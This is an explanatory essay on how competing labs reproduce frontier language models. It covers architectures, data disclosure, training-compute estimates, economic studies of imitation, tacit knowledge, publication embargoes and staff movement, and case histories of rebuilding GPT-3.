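# How published machine-learning research lets rivals reproduce frontier AI models, and what is hard to copy

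## What has to be copied to reproduce a model

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a huge amount of text how to continue a passage. Companies turn these networks into products such as chatbots and coding assistants. A small number of companies build the strongest ones, called frontier models. Much of the underlying research is public, so other groups can try to build equally good models. The group that first reaches a result is the leader, and a group that later tries to match it is a follower.

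The Transformer is the best-known case of research passing from a leader to its followers. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and six colleagues at Google presented it as a network for machine translation. They published the number and width of the layers, the formula for the learning rate, and the names of their public datasets (4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and 36 million English–French ones). They also reported that training took 3.5 days on eight Nvidia processors and linked to their code, so anyone with one well-equipped machine could repeat the project.

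Google's rivals quickly adopted the design. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, was a stack of 12 Transformer layers (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its new models still use the Transformer, though with a heavily reworked attention mechanism.

The rivals copied a design, but to turn it into a working product they still had to gather data, pretrain a network on it, post-train the network and serve it to users. Papers cover these later stages much less evenly than the design.

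### The stages of building a model

The architecture is the layout of the network: its layers, how they connect and what each computes. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network represents each token as a list of numbers. The Transformer's central operation, attention, lets each token draw on the others. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares a token's query with all the keys, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols:

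Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. A competent programmer can implement attention from this one line.

Papers convey a model's architecture better than they convey anything else about it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the shape of OpenAI's GPT-3 in a single table row: 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide, with 96 attention heads. DeepSeek also published the shape of V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights, or parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), for each token, or piece of text. V4-Pro has 61 layers, and in each one a token passes through 6 of 384 specialised blocks plus one that all tokens share.

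Followers may not need to copy a model's exact shape. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the prediction error of a 48-layer one. But they only tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a trillion-parameter mixture of experts.

Training data is harder to reproduce from published papers. Brown and colleagues listed GPT-3's five sources and the share of each in training, and said they had filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes. But they identified two of the sources, which made up 16% of the mix, only as "Books1" and "Books2", and didn't say which books these contain. DeepSeek discloses less. It reports using more than 32 trillion tokens of training text and names broad categories such as web pages, code, mathematics and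 long documents, but doesn't say where the text came from or in what proportions.

This is typical of the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 disclosure items, 34 of which concern inputs such as data, compute and training methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of those 34 points. Releasing weights did not guarantee openness either, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release theirs and averaged about 30 points out of 100 overall. One company earned all 34 input points, so full disclosure of these items is possible.

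The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the drop reflects a harder test, since the team wrote 55 new items and tightened others. But some companies also disclosed less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of text to reduce the error. This produces the base model. The more open developers publish the main settings in their papers. DeepSeek, for instance, reports V4-Pro's learning rate, its maximum batch size of 94.4 million tokens, and the steps by which it lengthened the training passages from about 4,000 tokens to a million.

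Accounts of what went wrong are rarer and probably more useful to a follower. DeepSeek's training error repeatedly spiked, and returning to an earlier saved state did not stop the spikes from recurring. Its engineers traced them to extreme values in the expert layers and found two remedies. One chooses the experts for each token using a slightly older copy of the weights. The other caps certain values inside the network at 10. The company admits that it does not understand well why either works. A follower who had only the layer diagram could have run into the same spikes without a remedy. Even with the published account, a follower would lack some details. DeepSeek writes that the system returns to normal training after "a certain period" but does not specify how long. This kind of know-how, which people gain from practice and their papers do not convey, is called tacit knowledge.

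A base model makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a finished product through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts. Brown and colleagues skipped this stage and tested GPT-3 as pretraining had left it. Post-training a current model is a major undertaking. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. It then merged more than ten of them into one model by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. The combined model writes an answer, the specialists compute probabilities for every possible next token, and training moves the combined model's probabilities towards theirs.

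V4-Pro's results on HMMT February 2026, a mathematics contest, give some idea of what post-training adds. The model solved 31.7% of the problems in its quick-answer mode and 95.2% in its most thorough reasoning mode. Both modes share one pretraining run, so the gap comes from post-training and the extra computation behind each answer, though the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. *DeepSeek-V4* sets out the algorithms and the loss function but describes the practice tasks, scoring rubrics and example answers only in general terms, so a rival has to make its own.

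The last stage is serving, which means running the trained model for users. The computation and memory this requires shape the design from the beginning. DeepSeek reworked attention largely so that, when handling a million tokens of text, V4-Pro would need 27% of its predecessor's computation per token and 10% of its stored attention data. Papers can explain these methods, but followers must find the chips, memory and bandwidth themselves. These resources can be scarce. DeepSeek left blanks in its own comparison tables because the services of two rivals, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, were too busy to answer its test questions.

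### The arithmetic of training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derived the factor of 6 by counting the operations for each token. To process a token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters to reduce the error takes about twice as many, or 4N, so each training token takes about 6N in total. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) treats the rule as the common approximation in the field.

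GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues calculated that training GPT-3, which has 174.6 billion parameters, took 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). A machine doing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years for that. Vaswani and colleagues estimated, from training time and processor speed, that their larger translation model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Within three years, OpenAI was using roughly 14,000 times as much computation to train a model with an architecture it could read about for free.

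Parameter counts alone can be a misleading guide to training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists DeepMind's Chinchilla at 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.34 trillion tokens with 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla is less than half the size of GPT-3, but training it took much more compute.

The rule has limits:

- It ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. For GPT-3, which read 2,048 tokens at a time, the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues put the omission at between 1 and 2%. With ordinary attention at GPT-3's width, the omitted part would equal the counted part at about 147,000 tokens.
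- In a mixture of experts, N has to be the number of parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion at a time. With 33 trillion training tokens the rule gives about 10²⁵ FLOP, some thirty times GPT-3's figure. Using the full parameter count would inflate that more than thirtyfold.
- It covers one successful run and leaves out experiments and failed attempts.

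### How results spread

Diffusion is the spread of ideas, code, data or trained models from the group that made them to others. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a research organisation's 2022 study of GPT-3 and similar models, distinguishes four ways it happens:

- Open publication: the makers release an idea, code, data or weights, or let someone else do so.
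- Replication: a follower trains a new model from random starting values, with an identical architecture, and comes within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks (standard tests).
- Incremental research: a follower makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets something comparable or better.
- Multiple discovery: two groups arrive at the same idea independently.

The 2% threshold is a convention, and a looser reading, "about the same performance", serves most purposes.

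Replication in this sense is less common than one might expect. Rethink Priorities found that incremental research had produced nine models in GPT-3's class before anyone completed a deliberate replication, two years after GPT-3. DeepSeek-V4 is also incremental research. DeepSeek based the links between the model's layers on another group's published method, but still had to make that method work at scale. Training often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers, so it added a mathematical constraint to fix this.

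Three more routes matter today. A follower can distil a rival's model by training on the answers the rival's service returns. People can change employers and take their know-how with them. The Transformer paper lists addresses outside Google for two of its eight authors and notes that they did the work while at Google. An intruder or an insider can also steal weights or secret methods. In 2022 Rethink Priorities left leaks and espionage aside because they did not seem to have played a part up to then. By 2025 Wan and colleagues were scoring companies on whether they disclose how they protect their weights from theft.

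A rival can have a model's weights without being able to make the model. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4 and, with enough hardware, run it or change it. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, describes further post-training of all the weights in the V4 models on Ascend processors. But the download does not include the training text, the filters that selected it or the record of failed experiments, so a rival cannot use it to repeat the pretraining with better data or at a larger size. When the leader moves on to a new model, the rival has to wait for another release or learn to train one from scratch.

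The two groups also differ greatly in size. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run a model like GPT-3 on their own. It was 85% confident that the only publicly known developers of such models were machine-learning companies with more than $10 million in capital, some of them working with universities or state bodies. These are informed guesses, but the gap is large enough that even sizable errors would not close it.

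### Three goals that are easy to confuse

Someone who claims to have copied a model may mean that they reimplemented its architecture, matched its benchmark scores, or built something people would choose to use instead.

Reimplementing an architecture takes a good paper and some programming. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) followed the architecture of GPT-2 and the published settings of GPT-3. Most of its experiments used models with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. These models were large enough for comparing design choices but much less capable than GPT-3.

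Matching a score takes data, compute and usually post-training, but the follower can use a different architecture. How close the match looks depends on the test. DeepSeek compared V4-Pro with leading closed models of early 2026, which users can reach only through the maker's service. V4-Pro solved 80.6% of the software repairs in the SWE-Verified benchmark, compared with 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, V4-Pro got 57.9% right and Gemini 75.6%. By the 2% standard, V4-Pro matched the closed models on the first test but fell far short of Gemini on the second.

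It is harder to establish whether people would choose the model. DeepSeek acknowledges that benchmarks don't fully capture what users experience, and it built private tests to narrow the gap. On 30 Chinese office tasks, graders who did not know which model wrote each answer rated V4-Pro equal to or better than Opus 4.6 in 63% of comparisons. On 30 coding tasks from DeepSeek engineers' own work, V4-Pro passed 67% and the older Opus 4.5 passed 70%, a difference of one task.

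DeepSeek also asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model. Just over half said yes and another 39% leaned toward yes, while noting trivial mistakes and misread instructions. DeepSeek ran these tests itself and surveyed its own staff, so the results are weak evidence about customers, who also care about price, speed and whether the service is available.

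## Economic studies of imitation, and how AI labs keep or lose their knowledge

Economists and sociologists were studying how firms and laboratories copy one another decades before large language models existed. They studied drugs, machinery and lasers, so their numbers don't apply to AI, but their explanations of what makes copying cheap or expensive may well apply.

### What it costs to copy a product

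In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of the cost of imitating new products. They collected data on 48 products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost covered everything the copier spent before reaching the market: applied research, product specification, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. Imitation time ran from the beginning of the copier's applied research until its product went on sale. The team divided imitation cost by the innovator's cost, and imitation time by the innovator's time.

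On average, a copy cost 65% as much as the original and took 70% as long, but about half of the copies cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much. For about one in seven products, copying was no cheaper than inventing, often because the innovator had long experience with related products and had know-how that its patents did not reveal.

Patents often failed to stop copying. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11% overall, about 30% for drugs, and about 7% for electronics and machinery. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the firm would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret. An AI lab faces a similar choice when it decides whether to publish a method.

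The sample was small and came from major firms in the northeastern United States. For 14 of the 48 products, no imitator had appeared yet, so the innovating firm estimated what a copy would cost.

A copier can save on research, but it still has to build the factory. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that the share of the innovator's costs that went to research helps explain why the ratio varied so much. For an AI lab, the final training run and the hardware for serving play the part of the factory. If research makes up a share r of the leader's costs, and the follower has to repeat a fraction f of that research, then:

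cost of copy ÷ cost of original = (1 − r) + r × f

Suppose experiments take 60% of the leader's budget and the follower can skip half of them. The copy then costs 0.4 + 0.3 = 70% of the original. If the follower can skip nine-tenths of the experiments, the copy costs 46%. These inputs are invented, but experiments do use most of the compute at AI labs, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A follower could therefore save a great deal if the leader's results let it skip those experiments.

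### Why a copier needs research of its own

How many experiments a follower can skip depends partly on what it already knows. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm needs related knowledge to recognise a useful outside idea, understand it and turn it into a product. They call this ability absorptive capacity, and they think firms build it largely by doing their own research and development (R&D). Cohen and Levinthal (1989) also argued in *Innovation and Learning* that firms invest in R&D partly to learn from competitors and universities.

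Their model can take this simplified form:

new knowledge = M + γ × (θR + T)

M is the firm's own R&D, R is its rivals' R&D, θ is the share of the rivals' findings that leaks out, and T is useful knowledge from universities and government laboratories. The factor γ is absorptive capacity, which lies between 0 and 1 and rises with M. A firm that reads every paper but runs no experiments has a low γ, so it gains little even when its rivals publish a lot.

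In Cohen and Levinthal's model, leaks also give a firm a reason to do research, because there is more to learn from others and the firm needs research of its own to learn it. Economists had mostly expected leaks to discourage research, because competitors share the benefit.

Cohen and Levinthal tested whether firms do research in order to learn, using data on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms. They had each unit's R&D spending as a share of sales from 1975 to 1977, and a survey in which R&D managers rated how much various sciences and outside sources mattered to progress in their industry. They assumed that basic science is harder to use than applied science because it isn't tailored to a firm's needs. Firms that do research to learn should therefore spend more where the relevant outside knowledge is hard to use. The data fit this prediction. In one regression, the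 coefficient was 0.189 for the relevance of basic science and −0.080 for applied science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on R&D where more knowledge leaked to competitors, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance under one of the estimation methods.

This evidence is indirect. Cohen and Levinthal used firms' research spending to infer that they learn from one another, but firms in industries close to basic science may have other reasons to spend heavily on research.

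If the theory is right, a published method will help groups that already train large models much more than it helps newcomers, so most of the groups that reproduce frontier models will be ones that already train large models. Cohen and Levinthal also warn of "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer recognise which new findings matter, and returning becomes more expensive. Hiring experts only partly solves the problem, because new staff need time to learn how the firm works and need colleagues who understand the field well enough to use what they bring.

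Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, use similar ideas to explain why some countries catch up with the most productive economies and others don't. In simpler notation, their equation for a follower's growth is:

g = i + m × (1/a − 1)

Here i is the growth from the follower's own innovations, m is the intensity of its imitation, and a is its level as a fraction of the leader's. The further behind the follower is, the more it gains from a given amount of imitation.

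Suppose the leader improves by 50% a year, the follower's own innovations add 10%, and m is 0.4. At half the leader's level, the follower grows by 10% + 40% × (2 − 1) = 50%, so it keeps pace. If it gets closer, it has less to copy and grows more slowly than the leader, and if it falls further behind, it grows faster, so either way it returns to half the leader's level. Imitation can therefore keep a follower at a constant fraction of the leader's level without closing the gap. But m may fall as the gap widens, because a follower far behind needs more skilled people to use the leader's work. In that case it may keep falling behind, much as in lockout.

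### What the laser papers left out

Even a well-prepared firm can learn from a paper only what the paper contains. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) studied how scientists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968, but military secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later staff at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain.

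The laser made a good test case because it cost only £500 to £2,000, anyone who had built one before could make the simpler version in a few days, and it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had succeeded.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working one. Collins mapped 12 such transfers, 4 of which involved someone moving for a longer period. The teacher's experience also mattered. Two people told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

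Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for others to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered no other information.

But often the builders themselves did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example that the laser would not work unless the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode was short. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. People who had visited a working laser knew to build a frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

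Builders could also take a detail too seriously. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, thought it had to follow them very precisely, and found the machining impossible. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes with complete success.

Collins acknowledges that he chose a case that suited his argument. The field was new, so few scientists had learned the necessary skills in training, and the work was experimental. He accepts that someone might have built the device from publications alone or reinvented it. Indeed, a British and a French laboratory built the more complex version at most six months after the Canadians. Secrecy and tacit knowledge were both at work, so the study can't separate their effects.

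Software differs from a laser in that a lab releasing its complete training code passes on every setting in it, including those whose importance the lab has not noticed. Collins's findings therefore apply best where developers describe their work in prose but withhold the code or data. As a small example, DeepSeek says only that training returns to normal after "a certain period". Another lab can find a workable length by trial and error, but a colleague who had worked on the run could tell them.

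### Whether labs with less compute can keep up

Epoch AI considers labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A lab with so much less compute can try to invent better methods than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of their models, which is called distillation. Epoch thinks distillation may shrink the gap severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

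A strategy can close the gap only if it helps the poorer lab much more than the richer one. If a new method makes both labs twice as efficient, the richer lab still has ten times the poorer lab's effective compute.

Epoch doubts that poorer labs can win by innovating more. It grants that having fewer resources encourages efficiency, and that labs lose less when an idea fails if their training runs are small. DeepSeek, for instance, has developed efficient methods for attention and reinforcement learning. But labs need compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and some innovations, including the Transformer, save more compute as models get larger. Richer labs can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

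Epoch also notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. This is weaker evidence for the importance of compute than it seems, because rich labs employ many of the best researchers and would probably make many of the discoveries even if compute played no part. Many poorer groups could also have afforded to train the original Transformer. Epoch concedes that these discoveries may not have needed much compute.

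The record on copying is more encouraging for followers. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not the specific architecture, loss functions or training methods, which DeepMind published the day RoseTTAFold appeared. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Epoch estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much compute.

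Reasoning models spread quickly too. After OpenAI released o1, the first of them, several labs produced their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its estimate for o1 is ten times as high, though it describes that figure as speculative.

These cases suggest that Collins's result doesn't hold everywhere. Skilled teams got a long way once they knew that something was possible and roughly how it worked. Epoch still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, for several reasons:

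- **Training takes time.** A follower that understood a new method immediately would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. This is a good reason to expect a delay. It doesn't show that the delay will grow.
- **Followers still pay for experiments.** MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from research costs. But if Cohen and Levinthal are right, those experiments may be what enables the two companies to use other labs' ideas. Nor do the figures show how much more they would have to spend if they had nothing to copy.
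- **Spillovers look modest in other industries.** Epoch cites an estimate that when firms working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2–3%. Even if that rate held all the way to a tenfold increase in R&D, the firm's value would only about double. However, market value is a poor proxy for the quality of a model, and Epoch says that the two are not directly comparable.
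- **Knowledge flows both ways.** The leaders also read papers and hire from their rivals.

The last point is the most important because the argument depends on who gains more, and a two-way flow need not be equal. A lab that is behind has more to learn from the leader than the leader has to learn from it, which is why the imitation term in Aghion and Jaravel's equation grows with the gap. But DeepSeek publishes its methods and weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic disclose very little about how they train their models, so the leaders can learn from DeepSeek more easily than it can learn from them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

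Epoch concludes, from evidence it describes as limited, that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier. It adds that the leaders can run more copies of their best models to speed up their research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch judged this effect noticeable at most but expected it to grow within a few years.

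The conclusion seems reasonable for labs that want to stay level with the leaders at all times. It applies less clearly to a follower that only wants to match a leader's older model, because that follower has a fixed target and benefits from everything other labs have published since.

### Publication rules and departing staff

Leading AI labs have become more careful about what they publish. Google changed its rules for releasing AI research in 2023, partly out of concern that its papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT, according to DP Tribune. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had gone further by introducing a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was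 worth publishing, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

Some of the research that Google DeepMind withheld would not have helped a rival build a model. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' accounts that the company also withheld work showing its own models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Still, DeepMind's shift toward withholding research fits the wider decline in disclosure that the Foundation Model Transparency Index recorded in 2025.

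The AlphaFold 2 case gives a rough idea of what a six-month embargo can achieve. Its details stayed private for about seven months, during which outsiders built a system that was clearly worse but still good. An embargo might do more to protect a trick that outsiders wouldn't guess, like the information behind Mansfield's two unpatented products.

Researchers can still change jobs when a lab embargoes its papers. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three direct competitors (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, Nolan reports).

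Some of the researchers who left had worked on DeepMind's and Google's best-known results. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) describes two departures within days of each other in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the Transformer paper, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 named authors have now left DeepMind.

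Companies pay a lot to keep or rehire such people. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back from his startup, Character.ai, though the price also covered a licence to the startup's technology. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% on the first Monday after the June departures.

DeepMind is still growing, however. It hired about two people for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1. DeepMind's number of specialists in language models and multimodal systems may be rising, although Zeki describes it as having a net loss of expertise in these fields because they were the specialty of 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. At two joiners per leaver, about 31 such specialists would arrive for every 19 who left, though their share of the staff may be falling.

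Zeki's figures show where people went, but not what they knew or how much of it they passed on. Collins's study suggests they could pass on a lot, since a third of the transfers he mapped involved longer stays by staff. Someone who has worked on a training run also knows which approaches failed, and papers rarely cover that. Cohen and Levinthal's caveat about hiring hardly applies to Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which already employ plenty of people who can use a newcomer's knowledge.

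Tighter publication rules might encourage people to leave. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, notes that DeepMind's hiring balance worsened as the rules tightened, and some researchers had joined for the freedom to do open-ended science. But over the same period, rivals offered very high pay and shares that seemed likely to soar in value, and DeepMind reorganised itself around its commercial models, so the data can't isolate the effect of the publication rules.

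Secrecy therefore probably does little to slow rivals that can hire a leader's staff. It should do more to slow labs that depend on papers. Chinese developers are partly in this position because, according to Epoch AI, the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay there. Some smaller labs do recruit from the leaders. France's Mistral AI, for example, has hired people from OpenAI.

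## Case histories: rebuilding GPT-3 and AlphaFold 3

GPT-3 and AlphaFold 3 allow a comparison similar to the one Collins made between laboratories trying to build the same laser. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 but kept its code and weights private. Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024 with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules. The first deliberate copy of GPT-3 appeared 23 months later, while the first rebuild of AlphaFold 3 took less than four months.

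### Who caught up with GPT-3

Ben Cottier's Rethink Priorities study traced the histories of GPT-3 and eight other models. DeepMind was the first to surpass GPT-3, finishing Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. The South Korean company Naver announced a very large Korean-language model in May 2021, and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo in August. Inspur, Baidu, and Microsoft and Nvidia jointly, announced models of this class before the end of 2021, and Google published PaLM in April 2022. None of these companies seems to have set out to copy GPT-3 itself, but Meta did, and it published the result, OPT-175B, in May 2022.

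Cottier's figures of 7 months for DeepMind's Gopher and 23 for Meta's OPT-175B make Meta look slower than it was, because the first runs to the end of training and the second to publication. Meta finished training OPT-175B in January 2022, about 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, about 18 months after that paper. Meta also started late, since Cottier estimates that its project took 78 days from start to trained model, compared with 92 for GPT-3. Meta was therefore not working on it for most of the 23 months.

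It is also doubtful whether OPT-175B performs as well as GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (*OPT*, 2022) gave their model the same number and width of layers as GPT-3 and compared the two on 16 standard language tasks. OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. Results on the other three were erratic because the test sets were so small. Cottier calculates that OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate on average, which only just meets his threshold for a replication.

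Even the tests were hard to copy. On one task, Meta's team ran OpenAI's own model through OpenAI's service and could not reproduce the published GPT-3 score, which suggests the two groups tested differently. Practitioners also complained that OPT-175B was much worse in use than its scores implied. Cottier later wrote that if he were starting again, he probably would not count OPT-175B as a successful replication. By that stricter standard, nobody he studied had replicated GPT-3, although several companies had surpassed it.

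### What the copy cost

Cottier's estimates for the two projects are as follows, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials and experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

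Cottier's intervals for team size generally extend about 50% either way. The second row is less certain than it looks, because he had no records of what the companies spent on experiments. He instead multiplied the cost of the final run by about three (with a range of two to five), relying on his own judgement and one expert's opinion.

The final run became about seven times cheaper mainly because Meta had better chips and used more of their capacity. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, which can do at most 125 trillion operations per second. Meta used the A100, which can do 312 trillion, or 2.5 times as many, and cost about the same to rent in 2022. Meta's engineers also kept their chips working at 47% of the maximum, 2.2 times the 21% reported for GPT-3. Together, these two differences cut the cost by a factor of 5.6, which is most of the sevenfold fall.

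The second factor partly reflects the first, because the A100 has more than twice the memory, so fewer chips are needed to hold a model. It also reflects Meta's use of Megatron-LM, free software that Nvidia had published for spreading one model over thousands of chips. Much of Meta's saving therefore came from waiting while other companies improved the tools.

Waiting a few more months would have saved more. In March 2022 DeepMind published the research behind its Chinchilla model, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier used DeepMind's formula to find the cheapest model with GPT-3's predicted error. It would have 15 billion parameters and train on 1.17 trillion tokens:

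6 × (15 × 10⁹) × (1.17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP

That is a third of GPT-3's training compute. A model like this would probably be about as good as GPT-3, though not a replica, since its shape is different.

A team's skill affects the price too. Cottier's model of a follower's compute bill amounts to this:

bill ≈ $0.82 million × K × D ÷ U

The $0.82 million is the 2022 list price of renting enough A100s to do GPT-3's calculations once at the chips' maximum speed. K is total compute divided by the compute of the final run, so it rises with every experiment and failure. D is the share of the list price the team pays, and U is the share of the chips' maximum speed it achieves.

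A top lab might own its chips (D = 0.3), run them at half their maximum (U = 0.5) and spend as much on experiments as on the final run (K = 2), which would cost about $1 million. A less experienced team might rent chips with a one-year discount (D = 0.63), run them at 30% of their maximum (U = 0.3) and need five times the compute of the final run in total (K = 5), which would cost about $8.6 million. These inputs are guesses, but with them the second team's bill is more than eight times the first's.

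### What held followers back

Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle and expertise in machine learning and engineering as the second. He estimates that for an average project of this kind, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries (90% interval: 3 to 81 times) and 31 times as much as gathering the raw text for a dataset like GPT-3's (7 to 97).

The ranking is plausible, but the two obstacles are hard to separate, because an inexperienced team needs more compute. Cottier acknowledges that salaries also understate how hard it is to assemble an experienced team. Price can't fully explain why so few groups tried, since by his guess thousands of companies and most states could have afforded the compute.

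DeepMind and Google had the compute and the staff. Cottier thinks they mainly lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that making them larger would improve them so predictably. A former Google engineer told him that labs like Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

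The evidence that these companies lacked the insight is stronger for Google than for DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models soon after he joined in October 2019, before GPT-3 came out, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3. If the insight was what these companies lacked, the most valuable thing in OpenAI's paper was the result itself, and OpenAI could not have announced the model without revealing that result.

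EleutherAI's attempt to replicate GPT-3 is the clearest test of the compute explanation. EleutherAI, an independent research collective founded for that purpose, had almost no money, but the cloud computing company CoreWeave let it use chips for free in return for learning what hardware such training requires. In January 2022 EleutherAI finished GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that used about 30% of GPT-3's training compute and performed worse than GPT-3.

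Sid Black, who did most of the work, told Cottier that EleutherAI probably could have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more chips. After reading a draft in which Cottier doubted this, Black put the chance at 40–50%. So even he was unsure that compute was all the group lacked.

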